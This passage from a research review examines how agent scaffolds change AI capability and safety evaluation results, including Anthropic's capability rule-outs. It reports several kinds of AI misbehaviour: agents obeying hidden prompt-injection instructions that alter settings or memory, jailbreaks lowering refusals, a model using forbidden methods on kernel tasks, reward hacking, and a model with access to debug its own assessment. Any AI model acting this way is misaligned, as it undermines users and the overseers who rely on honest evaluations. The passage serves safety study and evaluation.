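| With evolved memory | 75.3% | +5.6 | 63.3% |
| With evolved tools | 73.0% | +3.3 | 46.7% |
| With evolved middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 | 50.0% |
| With evolved system prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 | 46.7% |
| With all four | 77.0% | +7.3 | 53.3% |

The memory held 12 lessons from earlier attempts. The main tool was a 1,364-line command-line program that showed the model relevant hints from nearby files. The middleware, code that runs between the model's steps, forced a final check before the agent could finish. The system prompt contained 79 lines of general working rules. Lin and colleagues think those rules did harm when used alone because following them depended on the other three parts.

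The gains from the four changes made separately add up to 8.8 points, but together the changes produced 7.3, an interaction of −1.5. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts pushed the model to check its work before finishing, and the repeated checks used up steps. This supports the idea that gains from different parts of a scaffold overlap, at least on these tasks.

Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points, so memory accounts for about five tasks, the tools for three and the middleware for two. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and another run could well change their order. The memory also came from attempts at the same tasks used to score it.

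On the hard tasks, memory alone scored 10 points higher than the complete scaffold, so a user could have raised the score by removing features. The number of tasks is again small, but the result suggests that a model's score with every available feature switched on is not necessarily a ceiling for simpler versions. A developer who relies on an inability argument should therefore test some reduced scaffolds too, especially since dangerous tasks are likely to resemble the hard ones.

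### One allowance for every model and task

Lin and colleagues tried the finished scaffold on other models without changing it further. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 5.1. If a developer had used the 7.3-point gain from this search to set a fixed allowance of 8 points for later improvements in scaffolding, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have exceeded it. Even GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points when the researchers changed its reasoning setting in either direction, possibly because the search had fitted the scaffold's time and step limits to the original setting.

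On a different benchmark the allowance would have been far too generous. The same scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 75.2 to 75.6 per cent, or two tasks in 500, though it also cut token use by 12 per cent. In Guo and colleagues' figures, Gemini 3 Pro's scores in two scaffolds differed by 2 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 20.4 points on WebArena, which tests work on realistic websites. A generous allowance would lead a developer to restrict models that pose no danger, even though it might seem the safe choice.

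Small models can gain the most from better scaffolding. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold of the same name for models that run on a single consumer graphics card. The smallest model tested averaged 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other open-source scaffolds. Most failures in the other scaffolds were tasks that the model abandoned or never started. Mingbird runs its own checks on the files before it accepts a claim that the work is done. In a separate test on 18 new tasks, switching off most of these checks lowered the score by 0.152 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Wang and Huang built both the scaffold and the main benchmark, so the size of Mingbird's lead needs outside confirmation.

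Scaffolding can also have large effects on bigger models. Wang and Huang cite a preregistered comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA in which the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points.

A developer could instead measure an allowance for each model and each kind of dangerous task by running an automated search for better scaffolds during elicitation. The score after the search would replace the old best score, and how quickly the search was still finding improvements would indicate how much margin to leave. The developer would have to keep some tasks out of the search, since the gains on Terminal-Bench partly reflect tuning to its 89 tasks. The developer would also have to protect the resulting scaffold, because it would be good at the dangerous task.

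Even this measurement would go out of date. Lee, Nair and colleagues think their method became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents improved. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve other agents' scaffolds, finds that newer models are generally better at it. A model that developers tested in January may therefore gain more from a scaffold that a newer model writes in December, even though its weights have not changed.

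## Experiments on safety behaviour with the model held fixed

Researchers can measure a scaffold's effect on conduct the same way they measure its effect on capability, but with different counts, such as how often the model refuses a harmful request or follows an attacker's instructions. These experiments test an assumption behind trustworthiness arguments, that a model that behaves well in the tested scaffold will also behave well in others.

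### Refusals in chat and in agent tasks

Until 2024, most tests of refusals treated the model as a chatbot and asked it harmful questions. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) instead gave 15 models simulated tools and 110 openly malicious tasks, in categories from fraud to harassment. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1 per cent of the requests, GPT-4o mini 22 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85 per cent. The researchers wrote that such results "may imply" that safety training does not fully transfer to agents. Their caution was justified, because a model that seldom refuses as an agent may also seldom refuse in chat.

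They also found that a small change to the scaffold, a ReAct-style instruction to reason before acting, raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 49 to 62 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85 to 93 per cent. The benefit disappeared under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safety training, and both models then refused only about 13 per cent of requests even with the instruction.

Stronger evidence on transfer came in 2025 from MacDiarmid and colleagues. *Safety Under Scaffolding* summarises their work as showing that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Safety training based on human feedback did not prevent this in agent tasks, and tests with chat-like prompts did not detect it. A model can therefore behave well in chat and badly in agent tasks, at least if its training has already gone wrong. The finding does not show how common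 this is in ordinary models. It also compares different kinds of task, so it does not show what changing the scaffold does when the task stays the same.

### The same questions in four set-ups

David Gringras, the author of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this by giving the same questions to the same models in four set-ups:

- In a direct call, the model receives the question and answers it once.
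- In a ReAct scaffold, it can take up to five steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question.
- In a multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model criticises the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first can then revise it once.
- In a map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into smaller ones, separate calls (the workers) answer those, and a final call (the reducer) combines the results.

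The six models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each received 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A third set tests for sycophancy, which means agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful. The first three are multiple-choice, so software can score them by reading the chosen letter, while another model judged the refusals.

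This produced 62,808 responses, of which Gringras excluded 2,696, leaving 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were sycophancy answers that had come from an older Gemini model by mistake, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data, which is rare in AI safety research and leaves less room to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results. Gringras planned to treat results within 2 percentage points of each other as equivalent. Gringras departed from the plan by changing the main statistical model, adding Mistral Large 2, and adding the sycophancy test after realising that the original questions measured knowledge of AI instead.

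Across all four benchmarks, the models gave safe answers 75.9 per cent of the time in direct calls, 75.1 per cent in ReAct and 75.0 per cent in the multi-agent scaffold. Both scaffolds were within the 2-point margin. In map-reduce the figure was 68.6 per cent, a fall of 7.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra unsafe answer for about every 14 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had built much of the test software, which might have favoured that model, but the fall was still 5.6 points with Opus excluded.

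The ReAct result is less reassuring than it looks because it provides little evidence about agents that search the web or run programs. The scaffold called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in only 24 per cent of the recorded runs. In the rest, ReAct was a single call with a different prompt.

The multi-agent average hides a large change within one benchmark, BBQ. The models' accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent on questions whose accompanying passage contains the answer, but rose slightly, from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent, on questions where the correct response is that the passage does not give the answer.

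Gringras ran further tests that kept the number of calls at four and changed only the wording of the instructions. Minimal instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. Aggressive instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. On questions where the passage did contain the answer, the share of responses claiming otherwise rose from 9.4 to 31.6 per cent. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores for all six models, by as much as 18.7 points for Llama 4. The wording of a reviewer's prompt can matter more than the number of calls, but a diagram of the scaffold would look the same whatever the wording.

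### Why splitting the question lowered scores

Suppose a passage mentions Ana and Ben but doesn't reveal which of them forgot the meeting. The question is who forgot it, and the options are Ana, Ben and "cannot be determined". In map-reduce, one worker might be told to summarise the passage while another gets only the question "Who forgot the meeting?" The second worker never sees the "cannot be determined" option, so it may name somebody. If it does, the reducer receives that confident answer along with the original question and all three options.

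Gringras recorded the text sent to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions had answer options, but only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers contained any trace of them. Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt and retested five models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
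|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the five models lost 173 safe answers in map-reduce and regained 103 of them, or about 60 per cent. The samples are small, and the true figure for GPT-5.2 could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 67 per cent. The new prompts also told workers to take the options into account, which may itself have helped. Longer reasoning does not seem to have caused the fall. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

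### Changed conduct or a changed test

If a worker names Ben because it was given no other option, it has answered a different question from the one in the benchmark, so its answer is poor evidence that the model has become more biased. On this reading, much of the 7.3-point fall comes from a change in what the test measured.

A separate experiment confirms that the form of a question matters. Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7 to 53.3 per cent, and the BBQ score rose from 94.3 to 99.2 per cent. The least sycophantic model also changed from GPT-5.2 to Opus when the options were removed. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a model judged the open-ended answers.

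BBQ and TruthfulQA scores both rose when the answer options were removed. This rules out the simplest explanation of the map-reduce fall, that open-ended questions are harder to answer safely. The problem probably arises in the last step, when the reducer has to turn answers to open questions into a choice among options.

Scoring rules account for some of the other changes. Gringras counted an answer as unsafe if software could not find a chosen option in it. Under this rule, Opus's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks fell by 14.7 points in map-reduce, compared with 10.7 points when unreadable answers are excluded. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras detected refusals by searching for keywords. When a model judged them instead, four of five exploratory findings changed, and an apparent fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6.

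More than half of the loss on TruthfulQA and BBQ appears to come from the missing options, and the cause of the rest is unknown. The loss still affects anyone who uses this scaffold. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, DeepSeek picked the answer that matched a stereotype 2.7 per cent of the time in direct calls and 28.9 per cent of the time in map-reduce, and someone reading those answers would not know that a worker had not been given every option. A scaffold that drops answer options might also drop a user's instruction, although words from the system prompt reached every worker in the recorded runs.

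A better-designed scaffold can avoid most of the damage. LangChain's version of map-reduce shows workers the original question. On 50 bias questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with that version and 28 with Gringras's. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the 7.3-point fall should not be treated as the usual effect of delegating work.

### How a small average can hide large effects

The average for map-reduce combines models that responded very differently. This table gives the change from direct calls in percentage points:

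| Model | All benchmarks | Sycophancy test only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 |

On the sycophancy test, the five changes nearly cancel out, giving a pooled rise of 0.4 points. That figure is misleading for Opus and Llama 4, because map-reduce affected them in opposite directions. Opus's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0 per cent in direct calls to 32.2 per cent in map-reduce, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent, so the two models ended up close together.

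Gringras offers a tentative explanation. When a model splits one of these questions into smaller ones, it sometimes copies the user's politics, values or opinions into them. The final answer was sycophantic in 74.6 per cent of cases where this happened and 60.3 per cent where it did not. Opus copied such details in half of its cases and Llama 4 in about a quarter. The link between copying and sycophancy is a correlation from an unplanned analysis. If the explanation is right, a model that divides a task more thoroughly also passes on more of the pressure to agree.

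Gringras also calculated that the type of scaffold explains 0.5 per cent of the variance in the results, and the choice of benchmark 15.1 per cent. The first figure is small, but it describes the same data as the one extra unsafe answer in 14. For a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 74 per cent, the total variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The averages for the four set-ups have a variance of only about 0.0009, which is roughly 0.5 per cent of 0.19. Most of the variance comes from differences between individual questions, so even a substantial fall in the average for one set-up explains very little of it.

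The benchmark's share of the variance is large mainly because the tests differ in difficulty. In direct calls, the models' answers were safe 90.8 per cent of the time on BBQ and 33.8 per cent on the sycophancy test. This difference matters to someone comparing two published scores, but a developer can't make a model safer by choosing an easier test. The effect of a scaffold also depends on the benchmark, and this interaction explains 1.5 per cent of the variance, three times as much as the scaffold alone. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst set-ups.

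An average safety score can improve even when one model behaves less safely. Map-reduce raised the pooled score on the refusal benchmark by 8.4 points. Part of this was a real gain, since GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1 per cent of harmless requests, down from 57.1 per cent. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83.2 per cent compared with 94.4 per cent in direct calls. A developer worried about misuse would care far more about the change in Llama 4.

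### Attacks on agents in three scaffolds

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that take actions, whereas Gringras's scaffolds answer questions. The agents were OpenClaw, Hermes and the small open-source Nanobot. Each of the 128 cases gives the agent an ordinary task and hides a malicious instruction in material it will come across, such as a document or a web page. The cases cover six stages of an agent's use, from setting it up and installing extensions to repairing the damage after an incident. All outside services are simulated.

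They ran every case three times in each configuration and measured four things:

- Utility is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task.
- Attack success is the share in which the hidden instruction achieves its aim.
- Persistence is the share in which the attack leaves a lasting change, for example in the agent's memory or settings.
- Detection is the share in which the model explicitly identifies a specific security risk.

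Four of the six models ran in all three scaffolds. The other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ran only in OpenClaw, which makes 14 configurations. Attack success in the 12 comparable ones was:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

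Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot, a gap of 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4 did the scoring, and its verdicts on attack success agreed with fixed rules 89.7 per cent of the time on a sample of 360 runs, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap. Overall, the model still mattered more than the scaffold. Attack success ranged from 24 per cent for MiniMax to 67 per cent for Kimi when averaged across scaffolds, and from 33 per cent in Nanobot to 55 per cent in OpenClaw when averaged across models.

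Here, too, the same scaffold could be safer for some models and more dangerous for others. Moving from Nanobot to Hermes raised attack success by 28 points for DeepSeek and lowered it by 12 points for MiniMax. A developer that chose a scaffold based on another company's test could make its own agent less safe.

All four models did worse on safety in OpenClaw than in Nanobot, which is a smaller scaffold. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) lists 26 built-in tools for OpenClaw and 7 core tools for Nanobot, which has about 4,000 lines of code. More tools could give an attacker more to exploit, but nobody has tested this by removing tools from OpenClaw and repeating the attacks. Bai and colleagues suspect that the scaffolds differ in how they present the source of a piece of text and the user's permissions. Nanobot's better safety results may also reflect agents that did less. DeepSeek completed 80.0 per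 cent of its tasks in Nanobot and 94.5 per cent in OpenClaw. The share of runs in which the agent both finished the task and stayed safe was nearly the same in Nanobot and Hermes, at 51 and 53 per cent.

GPT-5.5 finished 92.7 per cent of its tasks in OpenClaw, but 75.6 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded, so completing tasks was not a sign of safety. Attacks on the agent's configuration had the highest success rate in every scaffold. They often changed a security setting during work the user had authorised, which makes the run look successful to the user.

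Recognising an attack helped, but was often not enough to stop it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified a risk in 92.2 per cent of runs, yet 54.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. In Hermes, it identified a risk less often (61.9 per cent of runs), but fewer attacks succeeded (23.8 per cent). A control argument that relies on the model's own warnings therefore also needs a mechanism that blocks the action after a warning.

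*HarnessRisk* has no direct-call baseline, and could hardly have one, because a model without tools cannot send data to an attacker or change a setting. Its results therefore compare scaffolds with each other and cannot show how much risk scaffolding adds to a model.

### Scaffolds designed for safety

If scaffolds can make a model's behaviour worse, developers can also try to design ones that improve it. Rosser and Foerster (2025) automated this design process in *AgentBreeder*. They started with seven hand-made scaffolds, most of which combine several model calls. In each of 20 rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new scaffolds by altering or combining those that had done best so far on a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark together. They ran the search three times, each with a different capability benchmark.

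The hand-made scaffolds scored between 18.0 and 40.8 per cent on the safety benchmark. The scaffolds selected from the three searches scored 86.0, 84.4 and 49.2 per cent, on average 79.4 per cent higher than the best hand-made one. Two of the three did worse on other tests, although Rosser and Foerster say that capability stayed the same or improved. The scaffold with 86.0 per cent for safety scored 62.0 on a reading test, where the best hand-made scaffold scored 78.0. The one with 84.4 per cent kept its general knowledge but lost about ten points on a test of helpfulness. The one with 49.2 per cent had no such losses, but it gained only about 8 points in safety.

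Some scaffolds reached high safety scores by refusing nearly everything. One scored 95.2 per cent for safety but only 49.6 per cent for helpfulness, while every hand-made scaffold scored at least 85 per cent for helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster excluded such cases from their main results. The search in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) guards against them by continuing only from scaffolds that still complete enough tasks. Automated rewriting can also make a scaffold perform worse. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a scaffold that the search had rewritten as a single block scored 35.0 on new tasks, below the original's 43.3, while versions changed part by part reached 58.3.

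AgentBreeder can also search for scaffolds that are capable but unsafe, and it found some. An attacker could use the same method on any model they can call freely.

Other researchers add specific defences by hand. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built four into the agent's loop. These filter incoming text, check each proposed tool call, limit which tools the agent may use, and restore an earlier state after an attack. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without extended reasoning, on 200 tasks under five types of attack and with no attack.

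Without defences, the agent behaved unsafely in 45 to 48 per cent of completed runs in a scaffold with a critic, 51 to 57 per cent in a ReAct scaffold, and about 62 per cent in a scaffold that saved skills to a lasting memory. Memory also gave the largest gain in capability in the tests of evolved coding scaffolds, so adding it can make an agent both more capable and easier to attack. With all four defences, the unsafe rates fell to between 26 and 39 per cent. In the scaffold with a critic and no extended reasoning, the share of tasks that received a meaningful response also fell, from 86.5 to 77.9 per cent.

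A safety policy in the system prompt, with no other defence, achieved between a third and 70 per cent of the same reduction. In every scaffold, it also beat two more elaborate alternatives that filtered text or audited actions. This is encouraging for developers with few resources, but a prompt works only if the model follows it. Lin and colleagues also tested only one model, with simulated tools, and even the best-defended configuration behaved unsafely in about a quarter of its runs.

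### What this means for catastrophic risks

Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, and deliberately left out help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Results on the measured behaviours do not predict one another, so they are a poor guide to the omitted ones. GPT-5.2's sycophancy score changed least when the answer options were removed, but its BBQ score had the second-largest fall under aggressive instructions to check for bias. Opus showed the opposite pattern.

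The small average effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold provide little reassurance, since a single failure can be enough to cause a catastrophe. Under the study's 2-point margin, a scaffold that raised the rate of some disastrous action from zero to one in a hundred would count as equivalent to a direct call. The samples are also too small to detect rare failures. If a model passed all 500 questions of one benchmark in one scaffold, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent.

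The large effects also do not show that a scaffold can make a model dangerous. Gringras points to research in which sycophancy led to more serious misconduct, such as tampering with the reward a model receives in training, but in that research training had changed the models. A scaffold does not change the weights, so the fact that Opus agrees with users more often in map-reduce does not imply that it is more likely to deceive its developer there.

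*HarnessRisk* comes closer to severe harm because its agents can leak secrets and make payments, though only in simulation. But its attacker is always an outsider, and none of these experiments tested whether a scaffold changes how often a model pursues its own aims.

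## Capability assessments in system cards

System cards are the main public record of how developers decide whether to release a model. One of the most informative on scaffolds is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. It reports the model's best score on one AI research test in each of two scaffolds. It rules out the capability of concern mainly on the basis of what 16 employees expected from scaffolds that nobody had built yet.

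### The tests that stopped working

In February 2026 Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic is concerned that AI able to do AI research could speed up progress until existing ways of assessing and reducing risk no longer work. To rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic has to make an inability argument, which means arguing that the model cannot do this work. The model's test scores have to be low enough that a better scaffold would not push it over the threshold.

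The testers gave Opus 4.6 various tools, rewrote their prompts after studying its failures, and experimented with self-reflection and external memory. They ran each test 30 times and in most cases reported the best attempt. The main suite had six tasks:

| Task | Best result | Threshold | Expert effort at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 190× (standard scaffold), 427× (experimental) | 100× | 1 to 8 hours |
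| Writing a scaffold for a weaker model | 0.975 | 0.9 | 8 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34× | 4× | 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot | 21.99 | 12 | 4 hours |
| Forecasting, hard version | Error of 5.86 | Error of 5.3 or less | – |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 65.8% of complex tests | 90% | 40 hours |

Anthropic named forecasting as the exception to the model's success, but by its own figures the compiler also fell short on the complex tests. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 on a second suite, made of scaled-down research projects. A score below Anthropic's threshold of 0.6 would have ruled out AI R&D-4, while a higher score called for closer scrutiny. Anthropic concluded that most of these tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out that level and said it would probably stop using them.

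Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to debug the software used to evaluate the model and to analyse the results. A model with dangerous goals could have used that access to distort its own assessment. Anthropic thought this unlikely for Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of such goals, but it expects the problem to grow.

### Two scaffolds on one task

A kernel here is a small program that carries out one of the heavy calculations in running or training a model. In the test, the model tries to make a kernel run faster. Anthropic estimates that a fourfold speedup represents about one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speedup about eight hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. The model's best result was 190-fold in the standard scaffold and 427-fold in the experimental one.

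The second speedup is 2.2 times the first, but the difference is larger in expert time. On Anthropic's scale, the new scaffold raised the best result from just under a working day of expert work to more than a working week.

The model had already passed the test's threshold of 100 with its standard result of 190, but the experimental result showed how much the standard set-up had missed. Anthropic inferred "some capability overhang", meaning ability that the model has but current tools do not bring out. It called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model", placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" and wrote that the margin to the rule-out threshold was unclear. Nobody could therefore say whether a later scaffold would take the model past that threshold.

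One pair of numbers can't show how far the overhang extends. Both figures come from the model's best attempts, and Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made in the experimental scaffold or how the scaffold worked. Anthropic also found that the model had used explicitly forbidden methods in two subtasks of a kernel test, but does not say whether this affected either figure.

Kernel work probably also suits scaffolds unusually well, because software can time each attempt and the scaffold can have the model use the result to try again many times. Much of a researcher's work can't be scored so quickly or with such certainty. The result is good evidence that the standard scaffold understated one skill, but much weaker evidence about the job as a whole. The compiler task would have been a useful second trial, since it was the 40-hour task on which the model fell short, but Anthropic reports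 no experimental-scaffold score for it or the other research tasks.

Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic did compare scaffolds on an ordinary benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5 per cent in the Terminus 2 scaffold and 64.7 per cent in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. Testing both made the product comparison fairer to a competitor's model, but the same practice would be more valuable on the tests that support a rule-out.

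### How 5 of 16 became 0 of 16

The automated tests were saturated, so the decision rested mainly on a staff survey. Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their field. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

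Five of the 16 had therefore put the model at the threshold or within three months of it. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this. For example, a respondent might also doubt that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

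METR reviewed this evidence as part of a wider assessment, for which Anthropic shared the questionnaire and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that one of the five never directly answered that the model was below the threshold. The accurate result was therefore that 15 people thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold and one answer was missing. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one, which METR (2026) treated as a significant problem in the original version of its review.

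The answer options were a more serious weakness, because the lowest probability a respondent could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, which is far too high to support a claim of very low risk, the survey would still have produced 0 of 16. METR recommended adding an option below 1 per cent or letting people write in a number.

Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. It was reasonable to question answers that looked inconsistent, but some of the other 11 may have assumed the threshold was harder to meet than it was. METR found no reason to think the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on anyone. It was more concerned that employees learned from the survey's title and opening lines that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and that the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we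 don't expect to see" within three months.

That heading also limited the scaffolding to "modest" improvements, a word Anthropic left out when it reported the result. The experimental scaffold had more than doubled the kernel result, which is hard to call modest, so employees may have answered a question that excluded the kind of improvement Anthropic had just observed.

The choice of respondents is easier to defend. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, but Anthropic reasoned that their work might be unusually easy to automate, so this one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. However, people who use a model less are also less able to judge what it could do in a better scaffold. METR, which has run randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, doubts that people judge such effects accurately, especially when they must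 estimate the upper limits of a model they have used little.

The written comments may be more informative than the count. Employees said the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself, did not understand the organisation's priorities and struggled to revise a plan. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job but lacked the context, tools and scaffolding, and thought fixing this would take significant effort. These comments support a rule-out for the next few months. They offer less reassurance over a longer period, because memory and retrieval are designed to supply context.

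The three-month allowance is also much shorter than the one-year buffer that Buhl and colleagues proposed. Anthropic planned to publish risk reports every three to six months, and its next one came out in August, about three months after the period in the survey question ended. Still, asking about future scaffolds addresses the scaffold premise more explicitly than a low test score would.

### Whether the decision was right anyway

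METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR relied heavily on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

Those months of use directly test the scaffold premise. Customers were free to build scaffolds that Anthropic's testers had not thought of, and none appears to have enabled the model to do a researcher's work. But this evidence came after the release, so it could not have justified the decision to release the model. Relying on customer use would also be a poor way to test for a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.

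A mistaken rule-out would have made less practical difference than the weakness of the survey suggests, which is probably the best feature of Anthropic's decision. Under its policy, crossing AI R&D-4 required a certain standard of security, which already applied to Opus 4.6, and a written case that the company had identified and reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals. Anthropic decided to write a report of this kind despite the rule-out, and the revised *System Card* (2026) records that the company published it on 10 February. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was correct but that the assessment process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers about later models.

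The uncertainty became less visible when Anthropic summarised the evidence. The system card had placed Opus 4.6 in a grey zone, but the February *Risk Report* (2026) describes it as "far from" being able to fully automate the activities needed for research and development in key fields. Both statements can be true because the *Risk Report* uses a higher threshold. A model might nearly replace a junior researcher and still be far from automating a whole field.

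But the report's evidence consists largely of the same tests and survey. If Opus 4.6 cannot do the junior job, it cannot do the larger one either, so the evidence supports ruling out the higher threshold, but it gives much weaker support for "far from", because the margin even to the lower threshold was unclear. The report's table of evidence records that the model reached or approached saturation on most of the main suite, but it omits the two kernel scores, one of which more than doubled when the scaffold changed.

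### New models judged against older ones

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3 of its policy. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the model's system card, the new version put less weight on whether a model had crossed a fixed threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. If a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic has to discuss how the model changes the previous risk report. The card still has a section on task-based tests, including a note on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

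Another summary, *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports a 399-fold speedup for Mythos Preview on the kernel test, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6 in the standard scaffold. On this task, a new scaffold had improved the older model's best result slightly more than a new model did. Someone projecting Opus 4.6's abilities from its standard score would have expected a 400-fold speedup to arrive one model generation later than it did.

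Anthropic assessed its next Opus models largely by comparing them with existing models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, finds the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the most capable model then on general release.

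Comparing a new model with a fixed, stronger one saves a great deal of testing, and the logic is sound if the stronger model is safe and is stronger at everything relevant. The comparison also avoids a problem with arguing that each model is only slightly more capable than the last. In its discussion of biology tests for Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that such reasoning can let a model cross an important threshold gradually without anyone noticing.

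Scaffolds make the comparison less certain. Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed that the same upgrade can help one model much more than another. In an invented example, the stronger model scores 70 and the new one 65. If a later scaffold adds 2 points to the first and 9 to the second, the new model leads 74 to 72. The weaker of two models in one scaffold may therefore be the stronger in another. A conclusion about models "overall" can also hide an advantage at the particular task that matters. An assessment by comparison relies on the earlier assessment's allowance for better scaffolds, which may be too small for the newer model.

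Comparisons also require the same conditions for both models. One trial tested whether a model could help biology experts write a difficult laboratory protocol. The experts made an average of 6.6 critical errors with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four. Anthropic acknowledged that the difference in time might explain some of the results.

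### A threshold for the pace of progress

METR had also objected that Anthropic's February assessment tried to rule out full automation, when AI could speed up research dramatically without it. For instance, if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress might become much faster even though people still chose the direction of the research.

By July 2026 Anthropic had a threshold for AI-driven acceleration in capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. For example, if models had previously gained at most 10 points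 a year on some scale, Anthropic would look for a gain of 20 points a year.

Unlike a test suite, this measure doesn't require anyone to guess which scaffold would bring out the most ability, because the pace of research already reflects the scaffolds that the company's researchers use, including private ones. A rise in the pace counts whether it came from a better model or from better tools around an old one. The disadvantage is that a developer can only observe an acceleration once it has begun. The word "expect" in the first condition partly makes up for this, but it again requires a forecast.

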